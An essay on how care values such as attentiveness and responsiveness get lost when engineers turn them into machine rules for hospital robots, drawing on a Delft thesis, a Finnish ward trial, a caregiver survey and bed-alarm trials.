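# Care Values and Machine Rules in Hospital Robots: The Semantic Gap and Its Safety Consequences

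## Care values, ward robots and machine rules

Hospital robots take over part of the work of a ward, such as carrying medicines, disinfecting rooms or helping to lift patients. Ward staff judge this work by qualities such as attentiveness, responsibility and competence, which moral philosophers call care values. A robot can act on a care value only after someone has turned it into a machine-executable rule, an instruction the robot can apply without further human interpretation. The rule often has the same name as the value but may not have the same meaning, and on a ward full of frail people a mismatch can hurt someone.

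In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot is carrying medicines down a hospital corridor as an elderly man, two days after hip surgery, walks towards it with one hand on the rail. A nurse steps out of a side room. She notices his tight grip, remembers that he nearly fell on Sunday, and sees that he is watching the robot instead of his feet. For her, being attentive means stopping the robot well short of him and walking over. With a different patient, it might mean staying back because he has practised this walk all week and wants to finish it alone. The robot's program has less information. Its laser scanner returns a cluster of points, which the software labels a person, and a rule that an engineer categorised as "attentiveness" requires half a metre of clearance from people. The corridor leaves sixty centimetres, so the robot slows a little and drives past.

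The scene is invented, but its details are ordinary. *From Learning to Relearning*, an analysis of bias in robot navigation, lists what a robot carrying medicine will meet, including wheelchairs, crutches, walking frames and staff rushing through the hallways in an emergency. The half-metre figure comes from *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a Delft engineering thesis by Landuyt (2026), which gives it as an example of how readily engineers can express safety as a number. Landuyt observes that attentiveness and dignity have no such ready definition.

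### Care as a practice

Care ethics is the school of moral philosophy that treats care as a practice of meeting particular people's needs within relationships. Writers on care robots mostly take their version of it from the political theorist Joan Tronto, author of *Moral Boundaries* (1993). In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) quote her explanation that care is a practice, and not only a principle or an emotion, because it joins thought to action and directs both toward some end.

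Tronto divides the practice of care into four stages, each with a moral element for judging it. A single episode on a ward can include all four. On an evening round, a nurse notices that a patient who never rings the bell has left her water untouched (attentiveness, in caring about). The patient is on a colleague's list, but the colleague is busy, so the nurse takes it on herself to find out what is wrong (responsibility, in caring for). She finds a note about swallowing trouble in the chart, sits the patient upright and brings a thickened drink (competence, in care giving). Then she watches how the patient takes it and, when the patient says it tastes disgusting, tries something else (responsiveness, in care receiving). Some authors call the last element reciprocity.

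Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, points out that these elements both describe what carers do and set a standard for how well they do it. A nurse who noticed the untouched water and took responsibility for it would still fall short of that standard if she gave the drink to a patient lying flat.

Nobody can permanently specify what that standard requires, however. The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe (2016), in *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, stresses that needs belong to individuals and can change within minutes, and she cites Tronto's warning that institutions which presume fixed needs are likely to do harm. The patient therefore has an active part in care, because someone has to convey the current need. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe add that the definition of each element varies with the practice, the setting and the patient. Engineers, however,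 write most machine rules before the robot is used with any patient.

Justice, which is not one of the four elements, was added later to the list of values for care robots. Hospital staff know it from another tradition, the principlist framework of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which Kimani summarises as autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice.

### What robots do on wards

Care robots have no agreed definition or standard appearance. Delivery is among their longest-established uses. The TUG robot carries sheets and medications through hospitals, and University of Twente's *Designing robots with care*, a news item on van Wynsberghe's 2012 doctorate, already mentions robots that distribute medicines and bed linen. Other robots disinfect rooms with ultraviolet light, and telepresence robots show a distant person on a screen at the bedside. The companion robot Paro has a purely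 social purpose. Developers have also built robots that fetch items or lift patients.

Kimani cites a review by Nieto Agraz and colleagues that identified over 100 social robots in nursing, but that is a count of designs, and any given ward may have few machines. Most AI in healthcare has so far done administrative or assistive work. *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* (Nettleton, Brown and colleagues, 2024) closely followed one trial of a remote-controlled robot on a working neurological ward in Finland. The nurses had hoped that Välkky would take over routine chores and free them for "real nursing", but once training began they struggled to see what use it was. Nettleton and colleagues report that the nurses' commitment came back, partly because the roboticists listened to their complaints and quickly fixed what they could.

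In 2026, many nurses still talk about assistive robots as a future technology. The participants in *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* hoped the robots would ease their workload and expected to keep supervising them. One said, "You still need to check the robot because it is about patient safety." Landuyt's case, a navigation module for a robotic porter, was developed largely in a simulated corridor.

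### Four forms of machine rule

Whatever a ward robot does, its software has to hold the instructions in some form that a computer can execute. Four forms cover most of what engineers use. For the man at the rail, "be attentive" might come out in any of these ways:

- A threshold sets a limit on a measured quantity: never come within 0.5 metres of a person.
- A cost term adds a penalty to the cost function, the formula by which a robot scores possible movements before choosing the one with the lowest total: add ten points for every second that a path spends within 1.5 metres of a person.
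- An if-then rule ties an action to a condition: if a person blocks the path for three seconds, stop and sound a chime.
- A learned policy maps sensor readings to actions after training on data, so that nobody writes the individual instructions: steer as human porters steered in a thousand recorded encounters.

A nurse could read the threshold or the if-then rule and object to it. The cost term is harder to judge by reading because its effect depends on the rest of the formula. If the formula penalises delay heavily enough, the path with the lowest total may be one that brushes past the patient. Landuyt likewise notes that standard navigation software, designed to minimise travel time, will favour speed over approachability unless someone intervenes. A learned policy may contain no written rule to object to, and if the porters recorded for its training were in a hurry, the robot may copy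 their haste.

All four forms rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that replaces a value nobody can measure directly. Kimani argues that when robots enter care, attentiveness shifts toward sensing, responsibility toward oversight, competence toward optimisation and responsiveness toward adaptive feedback. Her argument is conceptual and illustrated with published work on social robots, so it is better evidence of where losses might occur than of how large they are.

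### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the difference between what care staff mean by a value and what the rule based on that value makes the machine do. In the corridor, the nurse meant noticing that a particular man might fall that morning, but the rule specified only a distance of half a metre.

Other problems, such as sensor errors, are easy to mistake for this one. If the scanner had missed the man, a better scanner might have fixed the problem. But the scanner in the scene worked, and a perfect one would only have let the robot keep its half-metre distance more exactly.

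The gap is also different from a conflict between two values. If a patient at the far end of the ward needed those medicines urgently, the nurse would also have to weigh that need, and she might choose wrongly, but she would understand both of the things she was weighing. The program compares a delay in seconds with a distance in metres, and some of what matters may already have been lost in reducing the values to those measurements.

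Landuyt interviewed engineers at a robotics company and found that they wanted to help patients but lacked a method for turning that wish into a specification. Landuyt's thesis describes this as a lack of "moral skill" rather than "moral will". People outside engineering tend to suspect that engineers are indifferent, and Landuyt started with a version of that suspicion but gave it up after the interviews. One company that agreed to take part in an ethics project cannot represent the industry, but its example shows that the gap can persist even among people who care about closing it.

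Disagreement among staff is the hardest of these problems to separate from the semantic gap. One nurse would stop the robot, while another would let the man finish his walk in peace. No rule can match both, and better programming won't settle which nurse is right. But the half-metre rule doesn't capture what either nurse means. In practice, the two problems probably make each other worse, since an engineer who gets different answers from two nurses has good reason to fall back on a numerical rule.

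The literature uses the phrase "semantic gap" in two ways. Landuyt applies it to a gap between professions, where nurses and engineers use the same word to mean different things. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019), a safety analysis of autonomous systems, applies it to a gap between intended and specified behaviour, which arises where the normal conditions for a complete specification are absent. The definition above covers both, because it runs from the nurse's meaning to the machine's behaviour. But a nurse and an engineer might agree entirely on what attentiveness requires with a particular patient and still be unable to list in advance every situation the robot will meet. More conversation between the professions therefore helps much less with the second gap than with the first.

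The size of the gap also depends on the task. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe distinguish goal-directed activities, which aim at a result outside the activity, from practice-oriented ones, which are done for their own sake. Lifting a patient is both. The goal-directed part is raising someone at a certain angle, speed and force and setting them down safely in a wheelchair, nearly all of which can be expressed as thresholds. But during the lift a vulnerable person also learns whether to trust the carer, and thresholds cannot capture this part of the practice. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe conclude that hospitals may give the goal-directed part to a robot, provided they do not hand over the rest with it.

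### Care-centred value-sensitive design

Value-sensitive design is a method, associated with Batya Friedman, for taking account of values throughout the design of a computer system. Critics objected that it gave no grounds for choosing one set of values over another. van Wynsberghe (2012), in *Designing Robots for Care*, proposed care-centred value-sensitive design (CCVSD), which takes its values from Tronto's four elements. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* calls it arguably the most developed attempt to apply care ethics to assistive robots. In the version of van Wynsberghe from 2016 it has six steps:

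1. Describe the care practice before the robot arrives, by visiting the place and reading the relevant literature.
2. Analyse how the care values show themselves in that practice and who holds which role and responsibility. The description should cover the practice as it really is, faults included.
3. Describe the robot: its capabilities, its appearance, how much human input it needs.
4. Describe the practice again with the robot in it, from observation if possible and otherwise from the intended use, with a separate scenario for each prototype.
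5. Compare the scenarios for changes in roles, in relationships between people, in dealings between people and robots, and in the care values.
6. Recommend changes to the design, to the way the hospital introduces the robot, or to policy.

The method applies only to care practices, for which van Wynsberghe sets two conditions. The practice must respond to someone's need, and the carer and the person cared for must both take part in it intentionally. The robot only has to contribute to meeting the need. A delivery robot carrying medicines seems to qualify, but a study of "delivery" could easily leave out the man at the rail, who neither ordered the medicines nor will receive them. Landuyt avoids this by treating the corridor as part of the place where patients recover, so how the robot moves through it is also a matter of care.

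Steps two and four require a new description each time because van Wynsberghe thinks the ward and the practice change how people interpret a value and how highly they rank it. Her lecture slides, *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, use the lifting of a nursing-home patient to show that the type of robot matters too. An ordinary mechanical lift already makes attentiveness harder, because the patient hangs too high for eye contact while the nurse watches the remote control. RI-MAN, an autonomous lifting robot from Japan's Riken institute, would take over all four elements and remove human touch altogether. HAL, a powered exoskeleton the nurse wears and controls, bears the weight but leaves attentiveness and reciprocity between nurse and patient. The nurse's competence then includes mastery of the suit, whereas with the mechanical lift it is mostly a matter of getting the angle,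 speed and duration right.

She judges HAL the sound choice for hospitals and nursing homes, where a patient who trusts the nurse is more likely to be honest about symptoms and to take the medication. She allows that RI-MAN could be acceptable in a private home. She reasons from descriptions and does not measure trust. Landuyt provides some evidence that setting matters. In comparisons with 20 care receivers, carers and managers, the same robot behaviour counted as safe in a hospital and rude in a care home. The group was small and chosen for variety, so the result shows that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

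For a long time, more people admired van Wynsberghe's method than used it. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reported no known empirical study that had followed it. When Landuyt presented the method to working engineers, they found it gave little help in getting from step three, which describes the robot, to step four, which places the robot in the care practice. This criticism is slightly unfair to van Wynsberghe, who allows teams to go back through the steps and to speculate at step three about what a future robot ought to be able to do. But prototyping and coding take place between those two steps, and none of the method's six steps specifies how a programmer should express attentiveness as a number.

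## How nurses and engineers defined the same values

An engineer cannot write a rule for attentiveness until someone defines the word, and engineers and nurses may define it differently. Landuyt looked for such differences in the first phase of the Delft project, before work on the robot's navigation software began, by collecting what nurses and engineers said about six care values.

### Who took part

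Landuyt did the work as an intern at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a Dutch robotics company of 10 to 20 professionals and some graduate students. The company has a background in nuclear technology and remote-controlled machines and is expanding into healthcare. Landuyt chose it partly for that background, expecting engineers used to thinking about safety, distance and efficiency to contrast with care staff, who work at close quarters. This suits a study of friction between professions, but the gap may be wider here than at a company with a background in, for example, rehabilitation equipment.

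The four members of the core technical team each gave a recorded interview of 45 to 60 minutes. One led the project and had more than ten years' experience. The others worked on navigation software, on hardware and operational safety, and on getting the robot running in care facilities. They all knew the robot, Tiago, which has wheels and arms. The team had already deployed it in hospitals and residential care.

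The care side of the study was less structured. To spare staff another round of interviews, Landuyt joined an existing project in which the company and TU Delft were mapping what people valued in a nursing home. Landuyt observed interviews that the project's partners ran by their own method, and asked nurses and movement therapists ad hoc questions while the robot was in use. The thesis abstract describes all of these conversations as semi-structured interviews and gives a total of 19 stakeholders. Four of them were engineers, and some of the other 15 were apparently managers or medical staff.

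The engineers' views come from planned, recorded interviews, while the care staff's come from interviews that other people designed and from questions asked in passing. The care staff also worked in a nursing home, and Landuyt's own later comparisons suggest that nursing homes and hospitals have different requirements for robots. The study's findings about nurses may therefore not apply to hospital wards.

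### Six words, two sets of meanings

Landuyt sorted the statements under Tronto's four elements, treated reciprocity as a value separate from responsiveness, and added justice. The table gives Landuyt's interpretation of each group, with part of the supporting quotation.

| Value | Care staff | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Reading the body and other unspoken cues: "You can't see that on a robot" | Detecting obstacles with sensors: "Environmental awareness" |
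| Responsibility | Relieving staff of work: "It saved time" | Liability for failures: "If it goes wrong, who is responsible?" |
| Competence | Winning patients' trust: "People walk behind it... Then it works" | Finishing tasks: "If it can't do tasks... it's in the bin" |
| Responsiveness | Making patients feel heard: "You notice they start talking back" | Signalling the robot's status: "You press a button... then it says click" |
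| Reciprocity | Contact as part of care: "I prefer care with the coffee included" | An optional extra: "very nice to have... but subordinate" |
| Justice | Not excluding older people: "Older people don't understand that" | One general solution: "Personal is nicer... but not handy" |

The difference is easiest to see in the two remarks about responsiveness. The engineer means that the robot responds to a person by clicking to confirm that a button was pressed, while the nurse means that people respond to the robot. An engineer could probably build the click in an afternoon and test it repeatedly. No rule can guarantee the response the nurse describes, because it has to come from the patient, who may not understand the click even if it works every time.

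The engineer who worked on hardware and safety defined attentiveness in a way that a colleague could program directly: "Attentiveness is a trigger." If a sensor detects a patient leaving the bed, the system sends an alarm. Landuyt contrasts this with a care worker's remark that the robot makes real contact because "it goes with you" and invites you along, and calls the two definitions mutually exclusive. But they seem compatible, because the engineer is describing an alarm and the care worker is describing how it feels to move alongside a machine. A nursing home could reasonably want both. The danger is that a company will install the alarm and assume that nothing more is needed for attentiveness.

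### Colleague or tool

Landuyt also mapped the people around the robot and their relationships, and found that the two groups disagreed about whether the robot belonged to the care team. The engineers placed themselves outside the team, as people who solve its problems, and treated the robot as an external tool. The nurses treated the robot as a colleague and held it to the same social expectations as a person.

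This disagreement may account for several of the differences in the table. Someone who sees the robot as a tool would call it faulty for blocking a doorway, while someone who sees it as a colleague would call it rude. A tool is competent if it does its job, but a competent colleague must also avoid frightening the residents. The disagreement probably also affects which requirements reach the engineers, because customers list the functions they want from a tool but rarely think to write down that a colleague should step aside for a man with a walking frame.

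Two details complicate this finding. The nurse quoted on attentiveness said "I see the patient myself", which separates a nurse's work from the robot's. The interview script for healthcare workers, in an appendix to the thesis, also has them compare the robot with "a human porter or junior nurse", which makes them more likely to talk about the robot as a colleague.

### Good intentions without a method

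Landuyt concludes that engineers lack moral skill, not moral will. This conclusion depends heavily on what these four people said about their own work. The engineer responsible for navigation software said that developers should ideally build for the user and that "the ultimate goal is to see if it helps". But developers tend to neglect this aim, the engineer explained, because it is easy to measure how many kilograms a robot can lift and much harder to measure a patient's experience of it, and "because you cannot measure it, it is difficult to take into account". This engineer had not thought about the values very much during technical development.

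The project lead said that the team checks such qualities "at the last chance" because it has no structure for checking them earlier. The hardware engineer agreed that there was no fixed framework and said the team did these things "a bit subconsciously". The fourth engineer, who deploys the robot in care facilities, said that projects often start from an existing solution that the team has to fit to a new problem, and that this is where they get stuck.

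These remarks describe a plausible way for a care value to disappear without anyone deciding against it. Payload gets into the specification because, unlike patient experience, it has a unit of measurement. The team then adapts existing software, which contains settings that somebody else chose for other purposes. By the time anyone consults patients or nurses, most decisions have been made and are expensive to reverse. Landuyt says engineers need "intermediate-level knowledge", a term from design research for methods and patterns that connect a general theory with a particular piece of engineering.

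The interviews are better evidence that the engineers lacked a method than that they had good intentions. Engineers who tell an intern in their own office that they care about patients may well mean it, but few would say the opposite. Landuyt notes a version of this problem: people's later choices between robot behaviours did not always match the values they had stated in interviews. The lack of a method could also reflect priorities. A company that considered patient experience as important as payload would probably have found a way to check it before the last opportunity.

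Commercial pressure further complicates the question of whether the engineers lacked will or skill. Landuyt reports that they valued the new design tools partly because the tools gave them technical vocabulary for defending slower, more considerate robot behaviour against demands for optimisation. Engineers who need help defending a decision may already have the will and skill to make it, but lack permission or time.

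Landuyt ran something like an informal test of the explanation that the engineers lacked a method. The engineers stayed largely silent and treated the ethical requirements as boxes to tick when they received them as abstract text. After Landuyt redrew the process as a cycle with a definite output from each phase, they started pointing at parts of the diagram and arguing about trade-offs. A better diagram would probably not have changed much if they had simply been indifferent. But Landuyt drew the diagram, presented it and judged the reaction, and acknowledges that personal relationships within the team probably influenced the result. The lack of a method seems to have been part of the problem for these four engineers, but the evidence is not enough to show that it was the largest part.

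### How well the table stands up

Landuyt describes the table's entries as "consolidated" definitions from one project and warns against reading them as a general account of nurses and engineers. Each entry merges several people's statements into one meaning, which hides any disagreement among them. Landuyt reports high consistency within each group, but the engineers were four colleagues at one small company. Readers also cannot tell from the table whether any of the engineers talked about trust or any of the nurses talked about liability.

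One person coded the material, looking specifically for a semantic gap. The script for healthcare workers has a part with that title. It tells them that attentiveness in nursing "means noticing small changes", then asks whether a robot need only see a person as an obstacle or should also recognise confusion and pain. Few nurses would choose the first option. A more neutral script would have asked both professions what attentiveness means without suggesting an answer.

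The question on responsibility raises a bigger problem for the table. It covers who is responsible if a robot delivers medication and the patient takes the wrong one, and whether having to supervise the robot would double the nurse's workload. The question therefore already raises both liability, which the table presents as the engineers' meaning, and workload, which it presents as the nurses'. Landuyt adapted the wording for different interviews and drew partly on interviews conducted by other people, so it is hard to know how far these prompts shaped the answers, but they are a reason to be careful with that pair of definitions.

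Some of the quotations also fit their labels loosely. In care ethics, responsibility means taking on someone's need, but the nurse quoted on it is pleased that the robot saved time, which is close to the opposite. The nurse's remark about justice, that older people don't understand something, could just as well be a complaint about usability. The thesis is also inconsistent about reciprocity. In the text, Landuyt says that engineers understood it as a button click or a flashing light, but in the table the click appears under responsiveness and reciprocity is described as an optional extra. The slip is understandable, since many writers treat responsiveness and reciprocity as one value, but it shows how much the contrast between nurses and engineers depended on the coder's decisions.

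Nurses and engineers can describe a value differently and still recognise the same robot behaviour as good. When Landuyt later asked people to choose between two robot behaviours in three scenarios, the two robotics engineers and two clinic nurses in the published list all made the same choices. Four people are too few to settle whether the professions generally agree.

The contrasts in attentiveness, competence and responsiveness are the best supported, because the quotations for each are at least about that value. The contrasts in responsibility and justice need other evidence.

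### Caregivers who ask about blame

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger sample of caregivers, but no engineers, for *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*. They used an online research panel to recruit 298 people who reported professional experience in healthcare or a connection with it, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each participant watched videos of four kinds of robot: one that delivers supplies, one that helps patients into bed, one that monitors vital signs and one that helps people walk. Participants rated each robot on seven-point scales and could then write about its risks and ethical issues.

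Many of the caregivers' answers would have fit in the engineers' column of Landuyt's table. One participant imagined a robot taking the wrong drugs to the wrong room and asked, "Who takes the blame?" Another asked whether the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer would be responsible for an injury during a transfer. On equal treatment, one caregiver saw no ethical problem with a delivery robot "as long as it treats each person equally", which is close to the standardisation that Landuyt attributes to engineers. Others took the opposite view and wrote that care should adapt to each person, which might be difficult for a standardised machine.

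Saved time and lighter workloads were among the most frequent themes in both groups. The Dutch nurse's remark about saving time therefore seems typical of what caregivers say about robots, but it is not a definition of responsibility.

Several participants worried that psychiatric patients, children or older people might not understand what a robot was or how to use it. Londoño and colleagues classified this as a question of adapting robots to their context, whereas Landuyt classified the similar remark discussed earlier as justice. Neither choice is unreasonable, but researchers who put the same worry under different values will give different accounts of what nurses care about.

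Caregivers also differed by country. When participants wrote about fairness, those in the United States mostly meant biased algorithms and discriminatory data, while those in Mexico and Chile mostly meant whether hospitals and patients could afford the robots. The ratings partly fit that concern about cost. Participants in Mexico and Chile had more favourable attitudes to the robots, but their average intention to use them was about 3.5 to 3.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 to 4.9 in the United States. An engineer who removed bias from a robot's training data would address the main fairness concern in the United States but do little about affordability in Mexico and Chile.

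These results are less firm than they might seem from the size of the survey. Participants judged short videos of robots that most of them had probably never worked with, the written questions were optional, and most of the statistical differences were small. The researchers did not ask participants to define fairness but grouped their comments under the heading "impartial evaluation", after machine-translating the Spanish answers into English and having a bilingual researcher review them. However, two people independently coded a fifth of the answers and compared their decisions before one of them coded the rest, a safeguard the Delft study seems to lack.

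The survey shows that a robot company cannot assume that liability and equal treatment concern engineers but not care staff. A nurse asked to explain "responsibility" might talk about lawsuits. Engineers and nurses may well differ in emphasis, but the survey cannot show whether they do.

### Nurses who changed their minds

Landuyt recorded what people said during one phase of one project. *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* describes how nurses' views changed as they used a different robot, Välkky, in a Finnish trial. The researchers held three focus groups with nurses in May 2023, when training was just starting. In August, they interviewed six nurses who had operated the robot, two nurse managers and one patient. They also watched training sessions and talked informally with patients and roboticists.

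The nurses disagreed with one another from the beginning. The head of nursing described much of the work as repetitive and said a robot could lift patients and take vital signs, but not feed them, because many patients on the neurological ward had trouble swallowing. Another nurse called nursing "a human profession". When the researchers asked whether a robot could change a catheter, one nurse found the idea frightening because a robot knows nothing about pain or anxiety. A colleague answered that some patients might prefer a robot for something so intimate. Both had serious views of what attentive care would require, and a table with a single entry for "nurses" would have to omit one of them.

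Caregivers also disagree about taking vital signs. The Finnish manager saw it as a chore to automate, but participants in the survey by Londoño and colleagues often described it as a chance for contact and emotional support, and some feared that nurses would lose the skill. A company that followed her advice would remove something these participants saw as part of care.

Using Välkky gave the nurses new reasons for their opinions. One operator found that controlling the robot took so much attention to the camera and the surroundings that it distracted from the patients. Another could not tell where sounds on the ward were coming from, because the headset carried the noise of the robot's motors. A nurse controlled the robot throughout and understood what attentiveness meant, but the equipment made it harder to be attentive to patients. Interviews about definitions, held before anyone had driven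 the robot, would probably have missed this problem.

The division between nurses who see a colleague and engineers who see a tool was also not clear-cut in the trial. The nurses at first hoped for a useful tool that would take over routine chores, while a roboticist explained a break between training sessions by saying that "Välkky's neck gets tired". Patients' reactions depended partly on who accompanied the robot. They seemed at ease when a nurse in uniform walked beside it, but when a roboticist in ordinary clothes did, one patient asked where the nurse was.

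These observations come from a small group, and only one of the six patients who agreed to an interview was able to give one. The researchers also argue for treating care robots as changeable participants in care, so they were likely to notice moments when people treated Välkky that way. They spoke to the roboticists only informally. Of the three studies, only Landuyt's compares the two professions directly, so that contrast depends on four engineers at one company.

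Still, Välkky shows how quickly an answer can change. The patient interviewed, a man in his eighties, said he would find it repulsive to have the robot feed him. As he kept talking, he decided it would make a difference if a nurse were operating it, because he could talk with the nurse while being fed. An engineer who heard only his first answer would have written a rule against robot feeding and missed the patient's wish for conversation.

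## Attentiveness: noticing a need and detecting a signal

The patient in the Finnish trial who wanted to talk with a nurse while he ate seems to have discovered this need only by talking. Nobody had asked him about it. Attentiveness is the care value that covers noticing such needs. Hospitals have used bed alarms for part of this work for years, so researchers know more about what happens when a machine takes over attentiveness than when one takes over most other care values.

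### What counts as attentive

Kimani reports that Tronto defines attentiveness as the capacity to notice another person's need and to understand it as a moral claim on oneself. A visitor who sees a patient straining to reach a glass of water and walks on has noticed the need but has not been attentive.

Klaver and Baart (2016), in *How can attending physicians be more attentive?*, describe a harder case from their hospital research. A physician-assistant was covering for a sick colleague and helping in the emergency department when a nurse asked him to see a man with advanced cancer who had trouble eating. The man said he used to be a gourmand but "there is little gourmand left". The physician-assistant asked whether he was vomiting or whether nothing tasted good any more, then let the conversation move beyond food and learned that the man's real trouble was that he could no longer enjoy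 life as he used to.

In their second case, a woman who had recovered from cancer saw her oncologist twice a year, ignored his advice and told him small lies, and he played along. Klaver and Baart count this as attentiveness too, because it left room for what mattered most, her continuing to come to check-ups. A program that checked her answers against her records might have detected the lies, but the check would have given no reason to let them pass.

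Klaver and Baart had identified nine types of attentiveness and could usually explain why a carer showed one type and not another. They would have expected the physician-assistant to give the man brief, narrow attention on such a stressful day. From surprises like this, they conclude that nobody can be attentive on demand and that carers have to stay partly open about what they are looking for. The surprises are fairly weak evidence for the first conclusion, since the researchers classified each episode after learning how it had turned out, and a better model might have predicted the exceptions. The second conclusion is better supported, because a checklist of eating problems would not have led anyone to ask this man whether he still enjoyed life.

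Human carers often fall short of this standard. Klaver and Baart observe that when a patient cries and the carer can't find out why, the carer's attention tends to move to something he can understand or fix. Their *Managing socio-institutional enclosure* traces part of the problem to hospitals, which direct staff towards the patient's body. A machine that detects bodily signals could therefore strengthen this bias.

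Attentiveness differs from monitoring, politeness and vigilance, with which it is easily confused. Vigilance means staying alert for an event specified beforehand, as when a nurse watches a heart monitor for a dangerous rhythm. Monitoring means measuring the same quantity repeatedly, and a machine can do it all night without anyone acting on the result. A robot that says "excuse me" to a confused patient and steers round him is polite, but it has not detected that he is lost. Attentiveness can also be unpleasant. *Attentiveness is complex and political*, an Ethics of Care article on Klaver's research, gives the example of a patient who told a doctor that a necessary procedure was as painful as giving birth. An attentive doctor would have had to take that in and perhaps carry on anyway.

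### The bed-exit alarm

The simplest way to encode attentiveness is as a trigger, which is how one of Landuyt's engineers defined it. A bed-exit alarm works in four steps:

1. Staff decide that a patient is likely to fall.
2. They put a pressure-sensitive pad on the bed or chair, or on the floor beside the bed. Other products clip to the patient or use infrared or video.
3. When the pressure on the pad changes, the device sounds an alarm or alerts a nurse's pager.
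4. A nurse goes to the patient.

By the third step, the system is responding to a change in pressure instead of the patient's need. The pressure pad gives the same signal for a man making his usual trip to the toilet as for a man who has woken up confused and is looking for the stairs. It gives no signal for a woman who lies still because moving hurts.

*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites observational research in which 52% of alarm activations were false. When no nurse was already in the room, the average response time was 65 seconds. That may be soon enough to help a patient who sits on the edge of the bed for a while, but not one who stands up and falls straight away.

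### A thousand bed exits

Suppose patients on a ward leave their beds 1,000 times and need urgent help on five of those occasions. A detector catches 90% of the urgent cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, it produces 4.5 true alarms (90% of 5) and 99.5 false ones (10% of 995), so only about one alarm in 23 is real.

When a nurse hears an alarm, the chance that the patient needs help is about 4%. The detector seems accurate because the 90% figure is the chance of an alarm when a patient does need help. If each alarm takes three minutes, the ward's staff spend more than five hours on alarms, all but 14 minutes of it on false ones. This leaves them less time for other patients.

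After some weeks of this, the nurses may respond at once to only half the alarms. The detector would still catch 90% of urgent cases, but only 45% of urgent patients would get prompt help, an average of 2.25 out of five.

An engineer can adjust the detector by changing its threshold, the level of risk at which it raises an alarm. These invented figures show the kind of choice this involves:

| Threshold | Urgent cases caught | Other exits flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms per true alarm |
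|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 30% | 4.95 | 298.5 | 61 |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 4.5 | 99.5 | 23 |
| High | 60% | 2% | 3 | 19.9 | 8 |

An ordinary bed alarm is cruder than any of these because it is meant to go off every time someone leaves the bed. It would produce 1,000 alarms for five urgent cases, though every alarm would correctly detect an exit.

The real odds may be worse than those in the example. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device*, a ward study of one such alarm, puts falls at only one or two per hospital bed a year. If a patient gets up five times a day, roughly one exit in 900 to one in 1,800 ends in a fall.

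### What the trials found

Shorr, Chandler and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of an Intervention to Increase Bed Alarm Use to Prevent Falls*, tested bed alarms in 16 nursing units of an urban hospital, with 27,672 patients over 18 months. They paired units with similar earlier fall rates and randomly assigned one unit in each pair to receive training and technical support that encouraged staff to use a standard bed alarm. Staff in those units used alarms on about 64 days per 1,000 patient-days, compared with fewer than two in the other units.

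Shorr and colleagues concluded that the extra alarms had no statistically or clinically significant effect on falls or on the use of physical restraints. The trial took place in a single hospital and had less statistical power than planned, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

In Fierce Healthcare's *Preventing patient falls more valuable than bed alarms*, Ronald Shorr compares bed alarms to car alarms, which people hear so often that they stop reacting. The arithmetic above shows how this alarm fatigue could arise. But a trial that finds no effect doesn't show whether nurses ignored the alarms or ran to the patient and arrived too late. *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care*, a systematic review, counted the barriers named in studies of care facilities. Alarm fatigue made up about a fifth of the mentions, and the ineffectiveness of alarms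 used on their own made up well over a third. The most frequent favourable theme was that alarms improve care when staff implement them properly.

Later research has not shown that the alarms prevent falls. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* cites a 2018 Cochrane review that pooled two trials and found a relative risk of falling of 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 2.24. Alarms might therefore cut the risk by more than half or more than double it. In a later trial of alarms with motion sensors, more patients fell while the alarms were in use, though the increase was not statistically significant.

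Pu and colleagues instead removed alarms from wards that already relied on them. Their trial covered 18 wards in Melbourne and 157,037 occupied bed days in 2023 and early 2024. Each ward began with its usual practice and switched at a randomly chosen time to either fewer alarms or none. Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians voted on how many falls the alarms would have to prevent to justify their cost, the staff time they take and side effects such as broken sleep. The majority chose two falls per 1,000 bed days, so reducing or eliminating alarms counted as acceptable if the researchers could be confident that it added fewer falls than that.

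Wards that reduced alarm use had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed days than under usual practice, with an upper confidence limit just below the committee's margin. Wards that aimed for no alarms had an estimated 0.90 more, with an upper limit of 3.68, so the trial could not show that eliminating alarms was safe. Neither increase was statistically significant. Patients on the wards without alarms said that alarms disturbed their sleep less.

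Wards assigned to use no alarms met that target in only 29 of 45 monthly records. In wards that cut back on alarms, staff more often placed patients where people outside the room could see them, which might mean nurses had begun to watch for themselves. But in wards that tried to do without alarms, patients were less likely to have their call bell, table and phone within reach, so removing a detector evidently does not guarantee that nurses will notice more.

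An attentive carer might also have asked the patient about the alarm. GeriPal's *Bed alarms in hospitalized patients*, a commentary on the Shorr trial, points out that hospitals generally do not ask older patients for permission before attaching these devices.

### A weight on people

A mobile robot has to react to people before it reaches them, so engineers often encode attentiveness as a weight in its navigation software. The robot sorts what it detects into classes, such as people, furniture and other robots. The software then assigns each class a distance or a penalty, which the robot uses to choose its movements.

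*Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Semantic Navigation of Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments (2020)* describes a robot whose training reward required it to stay 0.8 metres from people and 0.3 metres from robots it worked with. The extra half-metre reflects the idea that people matter more than machines, but it is the same for every person. *Enhancing Navigational Safety in Crowded Environments using Semantic-Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Navigation (2021)* observes that different types of people behave differently and describes a robot trained to learn separate safety rules for each class of obstacle.

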